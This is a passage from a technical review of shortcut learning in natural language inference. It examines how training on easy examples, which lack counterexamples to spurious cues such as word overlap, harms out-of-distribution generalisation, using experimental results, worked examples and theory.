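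Sadat and Caragea (2024), in *MSciNLI*, did train a model on only the easy part of an NLI dataset. They collected pairs of sentences from scientific papers and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the easiest third of the training data, the ambiguous third and the full dataset. The models scored 73.7, 75.7 and 77.2 respectively on macro F1, which balances missed answers against false alarms for each label and then averages over the labels. The ID results on WinoGrande follow the same order. But Sadat and Caragea had no random third for comparison, so the easy third may have scored lower than the full dataset only because it was smaller. They also tested these models only in-distribution, on held-out pairs from the same collection.

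A model trained on the lowest-confidence third of MSciNLI scored just 34.1, whereas on WinoGrande, training on the equivalent third worked better than training on a random third. Label errors in MSciNLI are the likely reason. Sadat and Caragea labelled its training pairs automatically, using linking phrases such as "therefore" and "in contrast", and people who checked a sample of held-out pairs disagreed with 12% of the automatic labels.

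### Removing the suspected counterexamples

Other researchers had tried to make models more robust by filtering out examples that a shortcut solves. Reif and Schwartz argue that some shortcuts always survive this filtering and become harder to study. They propose deliberately making shortcuts more prevalent in the training data instead, using what they call bias-amplified splits. They remove apparent counterexamples to the shortcuts from the training set and test only on examples of that kind.

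They did this for MultiNLI, QQP and two NLI datasets designed to be less easy. For ANLI, annotators wrote examples that fooled existing models. For WANLI, a language model wrote new examples patterned on challenging ones from MultiNLI, and people then revised and labelled them. Reif and Schwartz flagged suspected counterexamples in three ways, each time with RoBERTa-base:

- **Low confidence.** They drew a data map and flagged the examples with the lowest confidence.
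- **Partial input.** They trained a model on the hypothesis alone, or on the first question of each pair for QQP, and flagged the examples on which this model had the lowest confidence.
- **Minority label.** They sorted the examples into ten clusters according to how similarly the model represented them internally. Within each cluster, they flagged the examples that did not have the cluster's most common label. For ANLI and WANLI, they flagged only the least common label, because the broader rule would have removed over 40% of the data.

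Each method kept 79% of MultiNLI, 82% of QQP and ANLI, and 87% of WANLI. This is a much looser definition of "easy" than the top third of a data map. For instance, the training set still contains many ambiguous examples after the low-confidence filter. The experiment therefore tests what a model loses when roughly the most difficult or unusual fifth of its data is removed.

Reif and Schwartz then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the easy part, on a random subset of the same size and on the full dataset, with three seeds each. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on the flagged test items, first after training on the random subset and then after training on the easy part.

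| Dataset | Low confidence | Partial input | Minority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 59.5 → 51.7 | 79.7 → 68.2 | 71.9 → 50.5 |
| QQP | 57.8 → 49.0 | 78.0 → 60.3 | 71.8 → 31.3 |
| WANLI | 17.6 → 13.7 | 58.0 → 43.5 | 59.2 → 25.8 |
| ANLI | 15.7 → 5.8 | 34.1 → 16.0 | 44.2 → 12.3 |

Accuracy fell in all twelve cases. Reif and Schwartz report that models trained on the easy part scored lower than models trained on the full dataset, by an average of 8.4 points for the low-confidence method, 16.2 for partial input and 32.5 for minority labels. The random subset is the fairer baseline, and against it the average drops were 7.6, 15.5 and 31.8. The two sets of figures are close because discarding a random fifth of the data made almost no difference.

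The losses were much smaller on the original test sets. Training on the easy part instead of the random subset lowered average accuracy across the three methods from 90.3% to 88.4% on MultiNLI, from 91.6% to 88.3% on QQP and from 55.1% to 51.2% on ANLI.

The flagged items account for all of the loss on MultiNLI. They make up about 21% of its test set, and accuracy on them fell by 13.6 points on average across the three methods. That alone should have lowered the overall score by nearly 3 points, but the score fell by only 1.9, so the models trained on the easy part must have done slightly better than the control on the other 79%. The same calculation gives a similar result for QQP, while on ANLI the flagged items explain most but not quite all of the loss. Someone who looked only at the ordinary test score could easily miss the loss on the flagged items.

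### Testing on items that a model has already failed

The flagged test items come from the same collections as the training data, so they are a selected subset of an ID test set, not an OOD test set. The way Reif and Schwartz selected them also makes some of the results partly circular.

The low scores mean little by themselves. RoBERTa-base had trouble with the low-confidence items, and a larger model of the same design probably will too on many of them. Even a RoBERTa-large trained on the full dataset scored 14.8% on the low-confidence items in ANLI, while random guessing among three labels would give about 33%. Some of these items presumably have wrong labels, so a model would lose points for answering them correctly.

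The random subset controls for the difficulty of the items and the amount of training data, because both models answered the same items after training on the same number of examples. The difference in their scores must therefore come from which examples they trained on. DeBERTa-large, a newer encoder model that was not used to flag items, showed similar average drops of 11.8, 15.4 and 31.1 points compared with full training, so the flagged items are not just a peculiarity of RoBERTa.

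But the control can't remove a second kind of circularity. The same rule determined which examples were removed from the training set and which items entered the test set. Removing every training example of some kind will usually make a model worse at that kind, even if no shortcut is involved.

The minority-label method is the most extreme case because, on MultiNLI and QQP, it leaves only one label in each of the ten training clusters. A model could fit the training data just by learning each cluster's label, but that rule would be wrong on every flagged test item. RoBERTa-large scored 31.3% on these items in QQP, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably relied on something like this rule. On MultiNLI it scored 50.5%, above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so it must have learned more than the clusters.

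Reif and Schwartz also chose the clustering settings that gave the largest gap between the easy part and a random subset on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. They then used those settings on the other datasets. This is reasonable for building a difficult benchmark, but it makes the 32.5-point drop closer to a worst case than to a typical effect of training on easy data.

Wrong labels could also exaggerate the drops. If annotators made the same kinds of mistake in the training and test data, a model would learn to repeat those mistakes from the flagged training examples. Removing those examples would lower its test score without making its judgements worse.

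### HANS and PAWS

Results on HANS and PAWS avoid most of these problems, because other researchers built both challenge sets independently of RoBERTa-base's failures. The labels in HANS also follow from its sentence templates, so annotator mistakes are unlikely. Reif and Schwartz tested models trained on the minority-label version of MultiNLI on HANS, and models trained on the minority-label version of QQP on PAWS.

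| Training data | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, not duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 99.8 | 56.5 | 94.2 | 17.7 |
| Random subset | 99.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 13.4 |
| Easy part | 99.8 | 2.9 | 95.6 | 4.9 |

Training only on the easy part reduced accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 55.7% to 2.9%. The model answered "entailment" to almost every pair, as expected if it relied on the word-overlap shortcut. Yet it had trained on nearly 310,000 pairs, and models trained on such easy parts still averaged 88.4% on the ordinary MultiNLI test.

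This is the strongest single result for the claim that easy data hurt OOD generalisation. It has a control of equal size, an independently built test with reliable labels, and an effect of more than 50 points, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 1.

In Reif and Schwartz's table, removing the minority-label examples lowered RoBERTa-large's overall HANS score from 77.8% to 51.4%. HANS scores are known to be unstable, but not by enough to explain this fall. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, note that published overall scores for an ordinary BERT-base range from 50.0% to 62.5%. Their own BERT-base averaged 54.0% with one training program and 69% with another. For RoBERTa-large, the two programs gave scores only 2.1 points apart, 80.0% and 82.1%.

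Performance on PAWS fell less because it was already poor. Even after training on all of QQP, the model labelled 82% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. PAWS targets the same reliance on word overlap, and training on the full QQP dataset had done little to correct it.

Both results concern the minority-label method, which causes the largest drops on the flagged items. They do not show how a model would do on HANS if only its lowest-confidence examples were removed from the training data.

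### Putting the removed examples back

Reif and Schwartz next returned some of the minority-label examples to the training set, in steps of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% and 70%. Returning 20% closed about half the gap on the flagged test items. For MultiNLI, that 20% is about 16,600 examples, or 5% of the resulting training set, and returning it raised the score on those items from 50.5% to roughly 61%.

After that, the gains came slowly. Even with 70% of the removed examples restored, the models did not match those trained on the full dataset. More data alone can't explain the early gains, since the random subset of MultiNLI had already done as well as the full dataset on these items.

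The slow later gains are harder to interpret. Reif and Schwartz conclude that models use additional counterexamples inefficiently, and that collecting more data will not be enough. Another possibility is that many of the items still unsolved have unclear or wrong labels. Accuracy on the flagged MultiNLI items is only 71.9% after full training, so more than a quarter of them remain unsolved.

Reif and Schwartz also tested whether using the easy part better could make up for the missing examples. They tried two existing remedies on the minority-label versions of MultiNLI and QQP. In self-debiasing, a deliberately weak model trained on a small sample (2,000 examples for MultiNLI) identifies the examples that a shortcut probably solves, and the main model gives these less weight. The second remedy was to train on the most ambiguous third of the examples, as Swayamdipta and colleagues had done,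 but to choose that third from the easy part.

| Training | Flagged MultiNLI items | Flagged QQP items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy part | 50.5 | 31.3 |
| Easy part, with self-debiasing | 50.7 | 33.1 |
| Most ambiguous third of the easy part | 51.4 | 32.5 |
| Full dataset | 71.9 | 73.5 |

Neither remedy recovered more than a small fraction of the loss, and the gains were about as large as the variation between seeds. One of them, training on the ambiguous third, had raised OOD accuracy when Swayamdipta and colleagues applied it to full datasets. Perhaps much of that benefit came from the kind of examples that Reif and Schwartz had removed, but the two studies used different test items, so this is only a plausible explanation.

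### Whether a result on one OOD test set carries over to others

Together, the two studies compare models trained on the easy part with models trained on a random part of the same size, using three OOD test sets. Training on the easy part lowered overall accuracy by 1.7 points on the Winograd Schema Challenge, 5.1 on PAWS and 26.4 on HANS. The three experiments also differ in their training data and their definition of easy, so the test sets alone don't explain the spread. But there is other evidence that the effect of choosing harder or easier data depends on the test.

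The pairs in NLI Diagnostics fall into four broad categories: word meaning, sentence structure, logic and world knowledge. Swayamdipta and colleagues' models trained on the ambiguous third of SNLI or MultiNLI outscored those trained on a random third in every category, by between 1.1 and 5.5 points.

The advantage did not carry over well to HANS. Bhargava and colleagues drew a data map of MultiNLI and trained models on the easiest quarter for two epochs, then on increasing amounts of ambiguous or hard data. With ambiguous data, RoBERTa-large started to do well on HANS at 5% of the training set, but it lost this ability before it reached 60% accuracy on MultiNLI. With hard data, it did well on both tests at about 25% of the training set, then lost its gains on HANS after a further 13%. BERT-base never did well on both tests at once. This procedure differs from that of Swayamdipta and colleagues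 because it starts with easy data, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They do show that a gain on handcrafted pairs is weak evidence of a gain on a challenge set.

A gain on a challenge set may not carry over to ordinary OOD data. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025), choosing MultiNLI training examples that the model was unsure about raised scores by 1.42 points on challenge sets but only 0.01 on standard OOD sets.

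ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well for many image tasks but is not a dependable guide in NLI. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found that the two are strongly correlated across many image classifiers, regardless of their design or the amount of training data. For language, *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2022) compared 19 pretrained models on eight tasks and found a roughly linear relationship on most of them. The exception was MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, where models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

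*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) notes the same inverse pattern in earlier results on three NLI benchmarks. It links the pattern to how much the test sets differed from the training data, since question-answering tests that differed less showed a positive relationship. ID and OOD results also diverged slightly among models trained on thirds of WinoGrande. On the ID test, the model trained on the third chosen by forgetting events scored 2.2 points higher than the model trained on a random third, but on the OOD test it scored 0.8 points lower.

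Even two OOD test sets for the same task may disagree, as Boglioni and colleagues found after controlling for ID accuracy. They tested language models at many points during fine-tuning. For each OOD test set, they fitted a curve *f* that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The residual at checkpoint *t* is

*eₜ* = (OOD accuracy at *t*) − *f*(ID accuracy at *t*)

A positive residual means the model did better on that test set than expected from its ID accuracy. Boglioni and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the residuals for each pair of test sets. If generalising beyond the training data were a single ability, a model that did unexpectedly well on HANS should also tend to do so on PAWS and the other test sets.

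There was no such general pattern. The correlations did not become consistently stronger as model size increased from 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, and it made little difference whether the training data came from SNLI or MultiNLI.

This is only indirect evidence about training on easy examples, because Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned on very few examples and compared stages of the same training run, not models trained on easier and harder data. Still, their results give no reason to expect the collapse on HANS to recur on text that merely comes from a new source. The WinoGrande experiment is closer to that situation, and the loss there was about seven puzzles out of 424.

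## Why the easy examples tend to be those a shortcut solves

One of Reif and Schwartz's three ways of finding suspected counterexamples was to flag examples on which a model had low confidence. This works only if counterexamples tend to be harder for a model than examples that fit the shortcut. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple features before complex ones. If the spurious feature is simpler than the core feature, the model starts to use it first, so early in training it gives the correct label a high probability on examples that fit the shortcut and a low probability on counterexamples.

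### One step of gradient descent with two features

A logistic regression with two input features is enough to show the effect. The label *y* is either +1 or −1. The core feature always equals 0.5*y*, so it predicts the label perfectly. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 and matches *y* in 90% of the examples; the other 10% are counterexamples. In this model, a larger feature represents a simpler one, because the same weight on it changes the prediction more. The spurious feature is therefore easier to learn but less reliable.

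The margin *m* of an example is *y* times the weighted sum of its two features. It is positive when the model favours the right label, and the loss is log(1 + e^−*m*). Both weights start at zero, so every example starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, or 0.69. At that point, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets each weight to half the average of *y* times the feature:

- Core weight: ½ × 0.5 = 0.25
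- Spurious weight: ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

| After one step | Shortcut holds | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature's part of the margin | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Spurious feature's part of the margin | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Margin | 0.525 | −0.275 |
| Probability of the right label | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Loss | 0.46 | 0.84 |

The core feature is equally clear in both kinds of example, and it alone would have lowered every loss to 0.63. The spurious feature accounts for the whole difference between the losses of 0.46 and 0.84.

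Further steps widen the gap at first. The loss on counterexamples peaks at about 1.15 after eight steps, and the model first gets them right after 37. By then the other examples have such low losses that they hardly affect the weights, while the counterexamples still do. (Without counterexamples, training would end in a different place.)

On a data map, these counterexamples would look hard to learn. If each step counted as an epoch and training stopped after ten, they would have a confidence of 0.35, a variability of 0.04 and a correctness of 0/10. The other examples would have a confidence of 0.81 and a correctness of 10/10. A longer run would move the counterexamples towards the ambiguous region, since the probability the model assigns to their correct labels eventually rises.

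With these feature sizes, the first step raises the loss on counterexamples whenever the shortcut holds in more than 62.5% of the data. But if the core feature were as large as the spurious one, the first step would lower the loss on counterexamples to 0.64, even if the shortcut held in 90% of the data.

### The general result

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for an idealised neural network. Let *C* be the strength of the core feature, *S* the strength of the spurious feature and *α* the share of examples in which the shortcut holds. Their condition is

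*S*(2*α* − 1) > *C*

When it holds, for a period at the start of training, majority examples (those that fit the shortcut) have a loss below log 2 and counterexamples have a loss above log 2.

At the start of training, the core part of the network raises every example's margin at a rate of *C*/2. The spurious part raises the margin of majority examples at a rate of *S*(2*α* − 1)/2 and lowers the margin of counterexamples at the same rate. The factor 2*α* − 1 is the majority share minus the counterexample share, because the two groups have opposite effects on the spurious part. If the spurious part's rate is higher than the core part's, the margin of a counterexample falls below zero.

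In this theorem, a feature's strength is how much the feature in one example affects the network's output on another. In a linear model, it is the square of the feature's size. The two-feature example therefore has *C* = 0.25 and *S* = 1, and the condition holds because 0.8 is greater than 0.25.

The proof relies on several simplifying assumptions:

- The network is infinitely wide and follows the "neural tangent kernel" approximation, in which the effect of one example's gradient on another example's output stays fixed during training.
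- The network's output averages zero over random starting weights.
- Separate sets of weights process the core and spurious features, and the network adds the two results.
- Each feature is equally strong in every example.

The theorem also covers only two labels and the average margin over random starts, and it does not establish how long the initial period lasts. A pretrained language model fits these assumptions poorly because it uses the same weights for everything in a sentence pair and starts fine-tuning with a lot of knowledge about language.

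Fazla and Hashemi conclude that any difficulty score that rises with the loss will mostly reflect the spurious feature. This would apply to average loss and to EL2N, the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. It would also apply to confidence, which falls as the loss rises. The conclusion goes further than the theorem, which covers only the initial period of training, because researchers often compute these scores over several epochs or after that period.

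Fazla and Hashemi's evidence for that step is experimental, and much of it comes from Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of land birds appear on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. They trained an image network and tracked its output for land birds on land backgrounds. The output for the background alone settled much faster than the output for the bird alone. Removing the backgrounds from the dataset also changed individual pictures' EL2N difficulty scores considerably, so the background alone could make a common bird look harder than an unusual one.

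Fazla and Hashemi also checked the condition on synthetic data with a linear model, and the behaviour of the counterexamples changed roughly where they predicted. In this test they measured a feature's strength by its size, although the theory uses the square of its size. The difference is small when the shortcut is reliable. At a majority share of 90%, the predicted boundary is where the spurious feature is 1.25 times the size of the core feature if strength is size, or 1.12 times if strength is size squared. Their other tests used four image datasets, and none used text.

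### Spurious features that are harder than the core feature

If simplicity bias is the cause, a spurious feature should do little harm when it is harder to learn than the core feature. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* by stacking one small image above another. The bottom image was the core feature and the top image was the spurious one. Each image came from one of two classes, such as coats and dresses, and in training both images always indicated the same label.

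Researchers measured the difficulty of each type of image by its prediction depth, roughly the number of layers a network needs before its answer stops changing. They trained a ResNet-18 network on pairs of images, one above the other, then blanked out the top image and tested whether the network could still answer from the bottom one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Core image (depth) | Spurious image (depth) | Accuracy from the core image alone (%) |
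|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.0 |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8 |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.3 |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5 |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5 |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8 |

The network relied on whichever image was easier. The spurious image matched the label in every training example, so the training data did not favour the core image, but the network still learned the core image when it was easier. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs was at least 98.9% in all six cases, so it did not reveal the failures. The result in the last row is less certain than the others because its standard deviation was 20 points across four runs.

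Whether a feature is easy also depends on the model. In another example from Murali and colleagues, the position of a white patch shows whether a digit is even or odd. A network that is sensitive to position learns this shortcut and does badly when the patch is placed at random. A network that processes each part of the image separately and ignores where it is cannot use the shortcut, so the patch does not hurt its performance.

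In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) instead varied the difficulty of the core feature, training small networks on synthetic two-dimensional points. When a straight line could separate the labels using the core feature, ordinary training did not lead networks to rely on the spurious feature until about 99% of the training points came from a setting where it was correlated with the label. When the core boundary was more complex, networks of a given size relied more on the spurious feature, though larger networks relied on it less than smaller ones.

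One result from Sreekumar and Boddeti complicates the claim that only easier spurious features do harm. They made the classes overlap, so no rule based on the core feature could always be right. When few training points broke the link between the spurious feature and the label, the networks relied on that feature, and larger networks did worse. A noisy core feature can therefore lead networks to rely on a shortcut even when the core feature is simple. This may matter for NLI, where annotators disagree about some of the labels.

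### Simplicity in text

In text, a feature can be easy to learn because it recurs often. The word "not" appears in thousands of examples, while the meaning of a particular sentence pair may depend on a combination of words that appears only once. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) builds a toy version of this. The spurious feature has two values, like the presence or absence of a word. The core feature has 50, 100 or 500 values, like the contexts around the word, and each value determines the label. A linear model can solve the task perfectly, but it has to learn every context separately.

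The table shows how many training iterations a single-layer linear model needed to reach 100% accuracy.

| Possible contexts | Shortcut right 96% of the time | 90% | 75% | 50% (uninformative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,680 | 2,664 | 1,420 | 306 |
| 500 | 11,127 | 7,912 | 4,321 | 576 |

With 500 contexts, training took 19 times as long when the shortcut was right 96% of the time as when it was uninformative. The models tended to stay at the shortcut's accuracy for many iterations, as they would if they were getting the counterexamples wrong throughout. A difficulty score taken during this stage would separate the examples the shortcut solves from the counterexamples almost perfectly.

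Chiang mainly argues, however, that pretraining weakens simplicity bias in language models. A model that has learned to fill in masked words can estimate from the context how likely a word such as "not" is to appear. Chiang proves that, under certain assumptions, this estimate is at least as informative about the label as the word itself and about as easy to learn from. Because the estimate comes from the context, a model that uses it relies more on the core feature.

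In the toy task with 500 contexts and a 96% shortcut, pretraining a two-layer model to predict the spurious feature from the context reduced the number of iterations from 1,953 to 857. With 50 contexts, it reduced the number only from 691 to 614, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Chiang points out that ordinary fine-tuning gives the model the whole sentence rather than the estimated probabilities, so the theory does not directly apply to it.

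Pretraining doesn't remove the problem. In a 2021 study of shortcut learning, Du and colleagues added a spurious feature to MultiNLI by putting an unusual quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples. DistilBERT, fine-tuned on this data, scored 82.0% on the ordinary validation set, about the same as without the marks. When they put the mark in front of every hypothesis in a set of difficult test pairs, the model answered "entailment" every time. This is good evidence that a pretrained text model will learn to rely on an easy spurious feature, although the mark was a far more reliable cue in training than most natural artefacts.

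In the same work, Du and colleagues found evidence that BERT learns shortcut examples first. They gave each MultiNLI training example a shortcut score and split the data in half by score. When BERT trained on the high-scoring half first, its validation accuracy rose quickly, then fell as it moved on to the other half.

But their score makes this result partly circular. Half of it depends on whether the words that most influence the model are strongly linked to a label in the training data. The other half depends on how similar the model's influential words are after the first epoch and at the end of training, and it is zero if the model's answer changed. An example that BERT learned early and then kept handling the same way therefore tends to get a high score, whether or not it contains an artefact. Du and colleagues also froze BERT's weights in the first epoch and trained only the layers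 on top, so their model after that epoch may not resemble a model early in ordinary fine-tuning.

They also report that in 25.3% of the MultiNLI training examples, the most influential word was among the 5% of words most strongly linked to a label. In 66.0% of the examples, one of the three most influential words was in that group. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because the group includes common function words, punctuation and numbers, so a word picked at random from a sentence would often belong to it too.

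### How many easy NLI examples contain known artefacts

The most direct test would be to count how many examples a known artefact solves in the easy region of an SNLI or MultiNLI data map and in each of the other regions. The available measurements approximate this in different ways.

By a rough estimate from Gururangan and colleagues' SNLI results, the hypothesis-only classifier solved about 72.5% of the pairs that the full model, ESIM, got right and about 34% of those ESIM got wrong. The classifier solved 67% of the whole test set, so the pairs it solved are only slightly more common among ESIM's successes than overall, but much rarer among ESIM's failures.

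Even the 72.5% overstates how many of these pairs contain a useful cue, because a classifier with no cue would guess right about a third of the time. If the hypothesis-only classifier guessed at random whenever it found no cue, a score of 67% would mean about half of all the pairs contained one. Correctness is also a cruder measure of ease than confidence during training.

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) studies hard examples, which it identifies as those that models forgot during training on MultiNLI, QQP and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In all three datasets, pairs with the positive label, such as entailment or duplicate, share more words on average than other pairs do. Among the examples that two simpler models forgot, this pattern reversed in MultiNLI and QQP, and the difference shrank in FEVER. The results for contradiction words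 were mostly similar, with an exception involving BERT and FEVER.

The forgotten examples contained more counterexamples than a random subset of the same size, so the remaining, easier examples contained proportionally fewer.

Keeping only easy examples may hardly change the share that fit the shortcut. Entailments with a negation word are so rare in MultiNLI that removing all of them would leave the dataset much the same. An easy subset could differ from a random one mainly in lacking a few counterexamples.

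*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures this more directly on ten datasets with known spurious features, eight of images and two of text. The text datasets are MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is negation words, and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious feature is any mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The researchers trained a model on each dataset, ranked the examples by EL2N and compared the easiest with the hardest.

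They report that the link between the label and the spurious feature was consistently stronger in the easy subsets than in the hard ones. The clearest figures come from a set of car pictures in which a nearby object matches the type of car 95% of the time. They measured the link by dividing an object's frequency in one class by its overall frequency, which gives at most 2.0 for two classes of equal size. The ratio was 1.54 for the hardest tenth of the pictures, 1.92 for a random tenth and 2.0 for the easiest tenth, which therefore contained almost no counterexamples.

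On CivilComments, EL2N was also much better than chance at picking out counterexamples. A score based on how far an example lies from the centre of its class in a pretrained model's representation was no better than chance on the same dataset when the model had not been fine-tuned. So when "easy" means typical of a class, how easy an example is may have little to do with whether a shortcut solves it.

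Dharmasiri and colleagues then trained new models on the subsets and measured their worst-group accuracy. For MultiNLI, this is the lowest accuracy on any group of examples that share a label and either all contain negation or all lack it.

| Training data (40% of MultiNLI) | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.8 | 60.5 |
| Easiest | 78.1 | 46.0 |
| Hardest | 61.5 | 46.0 |

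The result for the easiest 40% fits the shortcut explanation, since average accuracy barely changed while worst-group accuracy fell by 14.5 points. But training on the hardest 40% gave equally poor worst-group accuracy, even though negation was less strongly linked to the label in that subset, so worst-group accuracy must depend on more than the proportion of counterexamples in the training set. The pattern did not hold on a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the model had to recognise blond hair and gender was the spurious feature. Training on the easiest 40% of that dataset gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.0%, compared with 58.9% for a random 40%.

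None of these comparisons shows that an easy example is easy because of its artefact. To show that, researchers would need to remove the artefact and see whether the example became harder. Ethayarajh and colleagues did something like this by deleting one word at a time and measuring how far the probability of the recorded label fell. Many of the words that mattered most in SNLI were the artefacts that Gururangan and colleagues had found. However, deleting a word such as "not" also changes the sentence's meaning, so the drop isn't purely the result of removing a spurious cue.

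Word overlap raises the same difficulty. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that entailments were hardest for BERT when the premise and hypothesis shared no words, while contradictions with no shared words were the easiest. A model relying on word overlap would show this pattern. But recognising an entailment without shared words also requires more knowledge of what the words mean, so the core feature is probably harder to use as well.

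### Easy examples with a plain core feature

Many examples may be easy simply because the answer is obvious, as in the SNLI pair about a girl examining a rock and two men drafting a speech. If most easy examples were like this, calling them shortcut examples would be misleading.

Fazla and Hashemi's main theorem assumes that the core feature is equally strong in every example, which rules out examples that are easy because their core feature is strong. They drop that assumption in an extension of the theorem, where an example's loss can fall early because its core feature is strong, its spurious feature is helpful, or both. In the two-feature model, these cases can have almost the same loss. Suppose a few unusual examples have no spurious feature but a core feature of size 2 instead of 0.5. After one step, their loss is 0.47, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary examples that fit the shortcut.

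Sreekumar and Boddeti's results support the objection too, since their networks mostly ignored the spurious feature when the core feature was easy to use. BERT also gets only about half of the usable information in SNLI from the hypothesis alone, so the relation between the two sentences could still make many examples easy.

The objection changes what the shortcut account can claim about easy examples but doesn't refute the account. In the two-feature model, every easy example has a valid core feature, yet none is a counterexample to the shortcut. Training on clear, correctly labelled examples can therefore fail to favour the core feature over the shortcut.

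An obvious core feature can also make a counterexample easy. Real sentence pairs often contain several cues. In another extension of the theorem, Fazla and Hashemi show that the loss on an example rises at first only if the cues pointing to the wrong label outweigh the core feature and the helpful cues combined. An entailment pair with "no" in the hypothesis could still be easy if the meaning is obvious and most of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. The more of these easy counterexamples a dataset contains, the less a model trained on its easy part can rely on the shortcut without making training errors.

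## What a model cannot learn once the counterexamples are gone

Suppose a training set has 1,000 sentence pairs and a word-overlap rule gives the right label for 900 of them. On the full set the rule makes 100 errors, and training can reduce the loss by correcting them. A random third contains about 33 of these counterexamples, so the intended rule still fits the data better. An easy third drawn wholly from the 900 contains none, so both rules score 100% and the labels favour neither. On a new test set where the overlap rule holds for half the pairs, a model that learned it scores 50%, while a model that learned the intended rule scores 100%.

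The proportions are realistic. Of the MultiNLI training pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted as supporting or contradicting the word-overlap rule, 89% supported it.

In a real dataset the shortcut applies to only some of the pairs, and the model must learn to label the others too. A model can fit an easy training set perfectly by answering "entailment" when the premise contains all the hypothesis's words and comparing the meanings otherwise. Such a rule would explain how Reif and Schwartz's models trained only on easy examples could do well on ordinary MultiNLI pairs and still label almost every HANS pair as entailment.

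### Where the two-feature example ends

Gradient descent keeps changing the weights after the model has stopped making errors on the training data, so counting errors misses part of what happens in training. The two-feature logistic regression shows the effect of these later changes. Its core feature has size 0.5, and its spurious feature has size 1 and is right 90% of the time.

Once a linear model labels every training example correctly, it can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights, so the weights grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights nevertheless approaches the maximum-margin solution. Among all weights of the same overall length, this solution makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible.

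With logistic loss, each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^*m*), where *m* is its margin. This factor is roughly e^−*m* when *m* is large, so an example with a margin of 5 gets about 150 times as much weight as one with a margin of 10. As all the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to determine almost the whole gradient.

An equivalent way to find the maximum-margin solution is to look for the shortest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. With a core weight *c* and a spurious weight *s*, the full dataset sets two conditions:

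- Where the shortcut holds: 0.5*c* + *s* ≥ 1
- For counterexamples: 0.5*c* − *s* ≥ 1

Any weight on the spurious feature that helps one group hurts the other by the same amount. The shortest solution is *c* = 2 and *s* = 0, which uses only the core feature.

When the training set contains only easy examples, the second condition disappears. The shortest solution is now *c* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.8. A counterexample has a margin of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model gets every counterexample wrong. The core weight is still positive, but the spurious weight overrides it whenever the two features disagree.

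All the easy examples push the weights in the same direction, so the ratio of 0.5 to 1 holds from the first step. Longer training only makes the model more confident. After 1,000 steps, it assigns a probability of about 1% to a counterexample's correct label, compared with 98% for a model trained on the full dataset.

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers linear models, and *Position* (2026), an essay on machine-learning research, cites an extension to one class of deep networks. Soudry and colleagues also warn that other training algorithms, such as Adam, can lead to a different solution. Researchers often fine-tune language models with Adam for only a few epochs, so the maximum-margin result suggests what these models do but does not prove it.

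### Why full data can leave some of the shortcut in place

Even with counterexamples present, the two-feature model approaches its maximum-margin solution very slowly.

| Training steps on the full dataset | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| 37 (first gets counterexamples right) | 3.0 | 1.48 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
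| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.8 | 1.10 | 0.05 |

The spurious weight hardly shrinks after the first thousand steps. It matters less over time only because the core weight keeps growing logarithmically, so halving the ratio of spurious to core weight requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) calls this problem statistical skew. The weight on the spurious feature grows early in training, and by the time the counterexamples have most of the influence, the gradients are so small that correcting the weight takes a very long time.

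For the exponential loss, e^−*m*, they prove that the weight on a spurious feature of size 1 never exceeds ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of examples in which the shortcut holds. This limit is 0 at 50%, 1.10 at 90% and 2.30 at 99%. With logistic loss, the weight can rise above the limit, as it does in the table, before settling back towards it. At 100%, when no counterexamples are left, there is no limit.

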